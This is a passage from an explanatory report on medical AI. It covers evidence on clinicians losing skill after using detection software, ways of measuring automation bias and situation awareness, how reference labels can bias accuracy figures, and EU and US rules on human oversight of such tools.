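The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. If the fall is real and AI caused it, it also affects how trials of the software should be interpreted. Comparing only the last two columns makes AI look helpful, but doctors did better before AI was introduced than in either of those columns.

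But the table also gives a reason for doubt, because detection with AI on was lower than detection without AI had been a few months earlier. This difference could be due to chance. Perhaps doctors searched less carefully even with the software running, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The earlier and later patients in the study differed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. More than a third of patients had no recorded reason for their colonoscopy. The doctors' total workload may have risen much less than these numbers suggest, because the suspended screening had also taken up their time.

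Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The five women, whose initial rate was unusually high, therefore accounted for about two thirds of the overall fall.

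*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections, including that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. It also argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which did not fall significantly. However, that number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, which weakens the objection. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial fall.

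The speed of the change is also puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, they were unlikely to lose decades of skill in that time because of AI. A drop in effort or attention seems more plausible, and the researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. Replying to letters about the study, they say it was designed to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

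### Norway and Japan did not find the same fall

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

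| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced. The data are compatible with the experienced doctors' rate falling as low as about 23% or rising as high as about 31%, so a moderate loss remains possible. The inexperienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice by the last phase, which could have masked a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

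Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If they are right, using AI makes doctors less attentive when they work without it, but the effect fades once they stop using it altogether.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), counts against that explanation. It followed a hospital that installed AI in half its colonoscopy rooms. Doctors worked in both kinds of room for three years, and their detection rate without AI did not decline. However, their growing experience could have offset some loss of skill over that time.

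Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it, although the groups of patients were the same size. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small and the cancers averaged 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference to whether doctors saw them. The team thinks the patients probably differed in ways its matching missed.

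### Radiologists and surgeons: mostly predictions

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. Radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* mostly described deskilling as a worry about the future, not something they had experienced. They were especially concerned about residents who train with constant AI support.

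Surgeons' concerns are also largely predictions. The editorial *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that surgeons may gradually lose the ability to work without AI. It cites a review by Heudel and colleagues that documented worse performance when clinicians lost AI support. But clinicians may do worse without AI because it was helping them. To show that they have lost skill, researchers need to know how well they performed before they started using AI.

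Experiments with trainees have so far found that AI helps learning more than it harms it. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices at a Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first of two experiments, novices had AI during training, the later diagnostic task, both or neither. Those who had it only during training were more accurate on the later task than those who never had it.

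Their mistakes were also more alike than those of novices who had AI only during the task. This matters when two people read the same scan. If each misses 20% of cancers independently, they will both miss the same 4%. If half of each reader's misses are shared, that rises to 10%, though neither has become less accurate. Training everyone with the same software could therefore improve individual radiologists but weaken double reading. In the second experiment, however, novices who used AI during earlier diagnostic work later did better without it and made fewer mistakes in common, so the timing of AI support may matter.

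*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) examined whether trainees can catch an AI's errors. Eight radiology residents in Brescia scored the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays from 0 to 18, with and without AI. When the AI's score was off by 2 to 3 points, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. Beyond 3 points, their errors levelled out at slightly under 3 points on average. The residents seem to have followed the AI's moderate errors but resisted its gross ones. Despite its title, the study did not test whether the residents had gained or lost skill after they stopped using the AI.

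More senior trainees may be less easily misled by AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents, in which those at the higher level of training had 91% lower odds of automation bias. The cases were written descriptions, not images, but the result suggests why never-skilling is a concern, because doctors who never develop expertise would also lack the protection it gives against automation bias.

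For surgery, *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a small positive result. In the experiment, 24 novices used a surgical robot to stitch wounds in pig kidneys ten times over a week. Half of them practised with a red line predicting the path an expert's instrument would take, but nobody saw the line in the first, fifth and tenth attempts. By the tenth, those who had practised with it did better on six of eight measures, including some of speed and stitching quality. The experiment measured learning properly by removing the guidance, but it did not test whether the advantage would last or carry over to patients, or what trainees learn from a line that is wrong.

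### Practising without AI, and with AI that is wrong

One way to preserve a skill is to keep using it. In one of the letters about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling work or simulations with the AI switched off. They also recommend that hospitals separately audit performance with and without AI. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees and structured tests of competence.

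The colonoscopy studies suggest that switching off AI some of the time may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later procedures without AI, yet their detection rate in those procedures fell. If the cause was reduced attention, they may have needed feedback on what they missed as well as practice. A radiology department can provide both by using old scans with known outcomes, without withholding AI from current patients.

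Trainers can plant errors in simulated cases to teach clinicians to recognise the AI's mistakes, which unaided practice does not teach. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review about treating severe infections, recommends this kind of exercise but does not test it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a related approach, in which 22 British readers trained on 100 mammograms that showed the AI's decision beside the correct answer. They could see what kinds of cancer it missed and what it wrongly marked. This training prepared them for the main study, which did not test whether such training works.

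The Brescia results suggest that trainers should plant moderate errors, since residents already resisted the largest ones. Planting too many errors may teach trainees to reject good advice, for example if the AI is wrong on a third of the training cases but on only 3% of real ones. Trainers could tell trainees the real error rate and count rejections of correct advice as mistakes.

Clinicians also need feedback on how much they rely on AI, because they may not notice when they follow it too often. A hospital can record a radiologist's answer before and after she sees the AI's result, then compare both answers with the patient's eventual diagnosis. This would show her how often she corrected a mistake after seeing the AI's result and how often she abandoned a correct answer.

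In routine work, readers learn only slowly whether they still catch the cancers an AI misses. The British readers averaged 6,000 mammograms a year. At six cancers per 1,000 women, each would see 36 cancers a year, and an AI with a 20% miss rate would miss about seven of them. A reader who caught four of the seven one year and three the next would learn almost nothing about whether she was getting worse. Planted cases could give her 50 such tests in an afternoon, though she might search harder if she knew she was being tested.

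Surgeons can rehearse failures on a simulator. An instructor could freeze the anatomy overlay, let it drift a few millimetres off the duct, or have the robot hand back control while it is holding a bleeding vessel. The drifting overlay is particularly useful because the surgeon gets no warning that it has failed. Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that simulated practice can improve unaided technique, but it did not include failures of this kind.

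### Which skills can lapse?

Better tools may justify some loss of skill. Grover, who writes about medical education, argues that insisting on manual work is inefficient when a safe, regulated automatic alternative exists. He wants educators to decide which skills to give up, which to keep at a basic level for safety, and which new skills in overseeing AI to add.

Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about the Polish doctors. They prefer to call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and focus more on other tasks. For example, a doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps might spend more time exposing hidden folds of the bowel. The Polish study did not measure whether doctors did this. Van de Sande and colleagues consider such a shift safe only if people keep the abilities they need when the AI is missing, working badly or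 misleading them.

That condition is easier to meet for some tasks than for others, because checking a result sometimes takes much less skill than producing it.

| Task given to the software | How a person could catch its error | Could the person's own skill lapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a nodule | See whether the measuring line spans it | Largely, if she can still recognise the nodule's edges |
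| Finding nodules | Search the whole scan | No, if she is the safeguard against missed nodules |
| Labelling the cystic duct | Identify the anatomy herself, or order an X-ray with contrast dye | No, because she must know when to doubt the label |
| Stitching tissue | Inspect the finished stitches | Only if someone else can redo them in time |

Not every clinician has to keep every skill. A radiology department could have a few people regularly read a sample of scans without AI to look for errors that others missed. They could find a pattern of missed nodules early enough to help later patients and some of those already affected. In surgery, however, someone who can recognise a mislabelled duct has to be in the operating room before the surgeon cuts it. In both fields, these people would need successors, so some trainees would still have to learn to work without AI.

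## How these systems are measured, tested and regulated

Hospitals have to test surgeons to find out whether they would recognise a mislabelled duct. Asking surgeons how aware they feel is easier, but a surgeon who has mistaken one duct for another still feels well informed, so the answer doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Measuring awareness, workload and trust

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in flight simulators, stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks people what is going on. Researchers then compare the answers with what was really happening. In a simulated gallbladder removal with an anatomy overlay, they might ask:

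- Perception: How many tubes leading into the gallbladder have you uncovered so far?
- Comprehension: Is the tube that the overlay has coloured really the cystic duct?
- Projection: If you keep dissecting in this direction, which structure will you reach next?

A surgeon who gets the first question right and the second wrong has made the kind of mistake that precedes most bile duct injuries. But nobody can freeze a real operation to ask these questions, and the answers depend partly on memory. A surgeon who doesn't remember the patient's heart rate would lose a point, even though she could normally check it in a second. The questions can also change her behaviour. After one about the coloured tube, she will probably examine it more carefully.

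The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) can be used after real operations because people rate themselves. In its short form, they rate from 1 to 7 how much attention the situation demanded, how much they could give it, and how well they understood it. The score is understanding − (demand − supply). A surgeon who rates her understanding 6, the demand 3 and her supply of attention 5 scores 8. She might give the same ratings just before cutting the wrong duct. SART can show that someone felt overloaded, but it measures confidence as much as awareness.

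The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload with six ratings from 0 to 100, covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly people think they performed. Many researchers average the six ratings, so a surgeon who rates three scales at 90 and three at 10 scores 50, the same as one who rates all six at 50. The rating for a mostly calm hour also may not reflect two frantic minutes within it. A low score can mean that an AI overlay made the work easier or that the surgeon stopped checking it.

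Trust questionnaires measure people's attitude to an AI, which can differ from how much they rely on it, as it did among the radiologists in Gaube's study. A single rating at the end of a study also cannot show whether trust fell on the cases where the AI was wrong. Usability questionnaires can give the more dangerous design a higher score, because people may dislike a safeguard, as participants did in the ingredient experiment. A developer who aimed only for a high score might therefore remove the safeguard.

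Eye tracking doesn't rely on self-reports, but people can look straight at something without noticing it, as with the gorilla in the lung scan. They can also notice things at the edge of their vision.

### More willing to report disease, or better at detecting it?

AI can raise a reader's sensitivity simply by making her more willing to report disease. Signal detection theory separates this from an improvement in her ability to distinguish diseased from healthy patients, using two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of patients with disease whom she reports as having it, which is her sensitivity. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of healthy patients whom she reports as having disease, or one minus her specificity. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about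 −1.

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The first number, *d′*, measures how well she tells disease from health. The second, *c*, measures how reluctant she is to report disease, and is negative if she reports it readily. The table shows invented results for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | No AI | AI that only makes her more willing | AI that helps her discriminate |
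|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 69% | 84% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 16% | 6.7% |
| z(*H*) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| z(*F*) | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| *d′* | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| *c* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Patients with disease reported | 69 | 84 | 84 |
| Healthy patients reported | 60 | 143 | 60 |

Both AI tools increase sensitivity by 15 percentage points. With the first, the reader finds 15 more patients with disease but also raises 83 more false alarms. A hospital could have achieved the same result without the tool by telling her to report anything slightly suspicious.

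In the Stockholm mammography study, AI lowered readers' sensitivity and raised their specificity. Their *c* rose from about −0.2 to 0.2, which means they became more reluctant to recall women. Their *d′* also rose, from about 1.3 to 1.8, which means they got better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without.

The formulas assume that readers' levels of suspicion form two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy patients and one for patients with disease. Real data often don't fit this assumption, so a change in readers' willingness to report disease can look like a small change in skill. Both numbers are also averages over all cases, so they don't show separately what happens when the AI is wrong.

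### Why testing the algorithm is not enough

Suppose an AI finds 90 of 100 cancers. A radiologist working alone finds 80, made up of 74 of the AI's 90 and six of the ten it misses. With the AI, she can find up to 16 more cancers by accepting its correct marks, but she can also miss up to six that she would have found alone if she dismisses areas the AI left unmarked.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
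|---|---|---|
| Cancers both find unaided | 74 | 74 |
| Added by accepting correct marks | 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Kept although the AI missed them | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Total found with AI | 90 | 80 |

The software and the radiologist's unaided skill are the same in both hospitals. The difference could come from her workload, the display or her experience with earlier software, and a test of the algorithm does not include any of these.

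Conditions in a clinic can also stop software from working as it did in testing. CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper from Britain's professional body for ergonomics, describes how Google Health introduced software for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics. The software had been about as accurate as specialists on stored photographs. In the clinics, poor lighting spoiled many photographs, and the software rejected some that human readers could have assessed. Staff retook pictures several times, patients waited longer, and some received referrals they didn't need. When the internet connection slowed, queues built up.

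By the early 2020s, AI systems that were accurate in tests had not reliably improved doctors' performance. Vasey (2023), in *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies and found no robust evidence that such systems improved clinicians' diagnoses. In later trials such as MASAI, clinicians detected more disease with AI support, but these trials tested specific products in specific workflows.

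### When the answer key is wrong

Every accuracy figure depends on a reference standard, the set of answers that researchers treat as correct. Experts often produce it by labelling images, and having AI suggest the labels saves time. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. The people checking its labels correct 60 and accept the other 40. If the developer then tests the same AI against the finished labels, only 60 errors are counted, and its measured accuracy is 94% instead of 90%. A radiologist who reads the other 40 images correctly is scored as wrong on them, and software trained on the labels may learn the same errors.

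Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of reference labels can change a study's conclusions. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI deliberately limited to 70% accuracy. The two sessions were four weeks apart, and about half the students had the AI first. The researchers scored the answers twice, first against the labels of the public image collection that supplied both the X-rays and the AI's training labels, and then against grades from a radiologist and two trainees, who judged 23 of the 50 images too doubtful to call.

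| Answer key | Odds of a correct answer with AI, relative to without | Statistically significant? | AI errors that students accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, all 50 images | 1.23 times | Yes | Missed disease and false alarms |
| Panel, doubtful images left out | 1.16 times | No | All missed disease |
| Panel, doubtful images count as healthy | 1.02 times | No | 70% false alarms |
| Panel, doubtful images count as diseased | 1.11 times | No | All missed disease |

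With the original labels, AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Most of the gain came from the 23 doubtful images, where seeing the AI's answer raised scores by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 on the rest. On those images, the AI led students towards the collection's answers, which the panel did not consider clearly right. Researchers studying automation bias could also have reached opposite conclusions about which kind of AI error people tend to accept, depending on how they counted the doubtful images.

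The panel's grades are not necessarily more accurate than the original readers'. Its members agreed only slightly better than chance on the full five-grade scale, and they generally saw more disease. The experiment shows how much the results depend on the reference labels, but it did not test labels made with AI help, so it cannot show how much that help distorts them.

Developers can reduce the problem by having several experts label the test images without AI, and by using biopsies or later scans where these exist. They can also record disagreement in the label, for example by noting that two of three experts saw disease. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that a majority vote erases the fact that a case was borderline.

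### From a list of mistakes to a trial

Under IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard for medical devices, usability testing begins before a product exists. The manufacturer describes who will use the device and where, analyses the work step by step, and lists the use errors that could harm someone. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that produces a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The term doesn't imply blame, so a surgeon who clips the wrong duct because of an incorrect label has made a use error even if she followed the instructions.

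A company developing an overlay that colours the cystic duct green and the common bile duct red during gallbladder removal might include the following in its list.

| Foreseeable use error | Design change | Test in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon treats green as permission to cut | Colour only the common bile duct | Mislabel the anatomy and count wrong clips |
| Surgeon assumes uncoloured tissue is safe | Shade areas the software cannot assess | Leave the common bile duct unmarked and record how close she cuts |
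| Surgeon follows an outline that has frozen | Remove the outline when the delay exceeds a limit | Freeze it and time how long she takes to notice |
| Colour-blind surgeon confuses the ducts | Use blue and orange, with different line patterns | Include colour-blind surgeons |
| Surgeon presses the cutting pedal instead of the overlay pedal | Let the assistant switch the overlay | Ask for the overlay during a simulated bleed |

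Manufacturers are supposed to design a danger out if they can, add a safeguard if they can't, and rely on warnings and training last. Some design changes have drawbacks. Colouring only the common bile duct makes a surgeon less likely to treat the overlay as a guide to where to cut, but removes a label she may find useful. It also makes the second error on the list more likely, because the cystic duct is now uncoloured too.

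The company would try early versions with a few surgeons, revise the design, and test the final version in realistic simulations. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each group of users for this final test. If one surgeon in ten would make a particular error, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 surgeons will make it during the test. If one in 100 would, the chance is only 14%, so a test without errors cannot show that a dangerous error is rare. The company should therefore ask every surgeon who makes an error what they saw and thought at the time, since one good explanation may be more useful than the error rate.

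The next stage is early clinical evaluation, when researchers first use AI decision support on patients. DECIDE-AI, which the London pituitary team followed, is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report at this stage. Vasey developed it by surveying 151 experts from 18 countries. Because the checklist covers only reporting, a study can meet every item and still find that the tool is dangerous.

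IDEAL, a framework for evaluating new surgical techniques, covers every stage from idea to long-term study. It takes into account that surgeons and engineers keep changing a technique while they learn it, which would undermine a randomised trial begun too early. The company might first use its overlay on ten patients, with an X-ray of the bile ducts as an independent check. It could then test the overlay at several hospitals until the design and the surgeons' performance were stable, before running a randomised trial. Rare bile duct injuries would have to be counted in a registry over many years.

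Monitoring has to continue because updates, new cameras and different patients can change how the software performs. If the overlay normally switches itself off in 5% of operations and this rises to 7% after an update, a manufacturer monitoring 2,000 operations a month would see about 140 such events instead of 100, which is unlikely to be chance. A hospital with 40 operations a month would see two or three either way. Neither could use this count to find operations in which the overlay coloured the wrong duct with high confidence and the surgeon agreed with it. Finding those requires someone to compare recordings with patients' outcomes.

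### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers human oversight in *Article 14*. In the European Commission's online edition, as of July 2026, the article requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. They must be able to stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state", so cutting the power would not be enough for a robot that is holding a torn vessel closed.

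Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply to medical devices. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law postponed the date to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then will come under the rule only if its design later changes significantly, although separate provisions cover systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older tool that never had to meet Article 14.

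The rule covers only some medical tools. According to The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), an AI tool is high-risk only if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside certification body must assess it. A proposed reform of device law could move some software out of this group. According to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, software for less serious conditions could fall into the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products. Software that looks for cancer would presumably stay in a higher class.

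The same reform may change how the AI Act applies to the remaining devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both sets of rules, though its position is not yet law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

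In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of its recommendations for themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. Tools that mark nodules, rank scans or outline ducts therefore remain devices. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. The agency cannot waive the condition about images, however, because it is part of the law Congress passed.

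Software that summarises written records for a cancer meeting might avoid FDA review, partly because a doctor is able to check it, whether or not she has the time.

### Recalls and oversight on paper

Some problems are discovered only after a product is on sale. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* describes a study in *JAMA Health Forum* that linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 FDA recalls, about 43% of which occurred within a year of authorisation. The researchers suggested that the approval process may overlook early failures.

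The 43% is the share of recalls that occurred in a device's first year, not the share of devices that fail in that time, and those 60 devices had about three recalls each. Many AI devices are also too recent to have had late recalls, which raises the proportion of early ones. A recall may mean a software correction rather than removal from the market, and the fault may lie outside the AI. However, a manufacturer can recall a product only after someone notices a problem. A nodule missed by both the AI and the radiologist may never lead to a report, and the cause may remain unclear even when a problem is reported, as with TruDi.

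This matters more if regulators come to depend on such reports. AboutPharma describes the proposed European reform as a move from checks at fixed intervals to checks prompted by signs of trouble. Some of those signs will never appear if the people supervising the AI tend to share its errors.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty to make people aware of automation bias as a duty merely to notify them of it. A company might add a paragraph to the manual, but experiments give little reason to expect that a warning alone would protect a hurried radiologist. The duty also falls on the provider, although the hospital controls the radiologist's workload, training and working conditions. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organisations that use high-risk systems have their own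 duty to ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent.

Enforcement would also be difficult because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. They also warn that pushing people to resist the AI could make them reject good advice. They want technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI and to hold both providers and the organisations using the systems responsible. Those standards are late, and the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

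Gitau recommends interfaces that make disagreement easy and audits that reveal patterns of error, to keep doctors from being only "nominally in the loop". A regulator could go further and ask for results from tests with planted errors. For example, if the AI misses ten cancers and radiologists working with it find only four, human review has failed in six cases, even if a radiologist signed every report.
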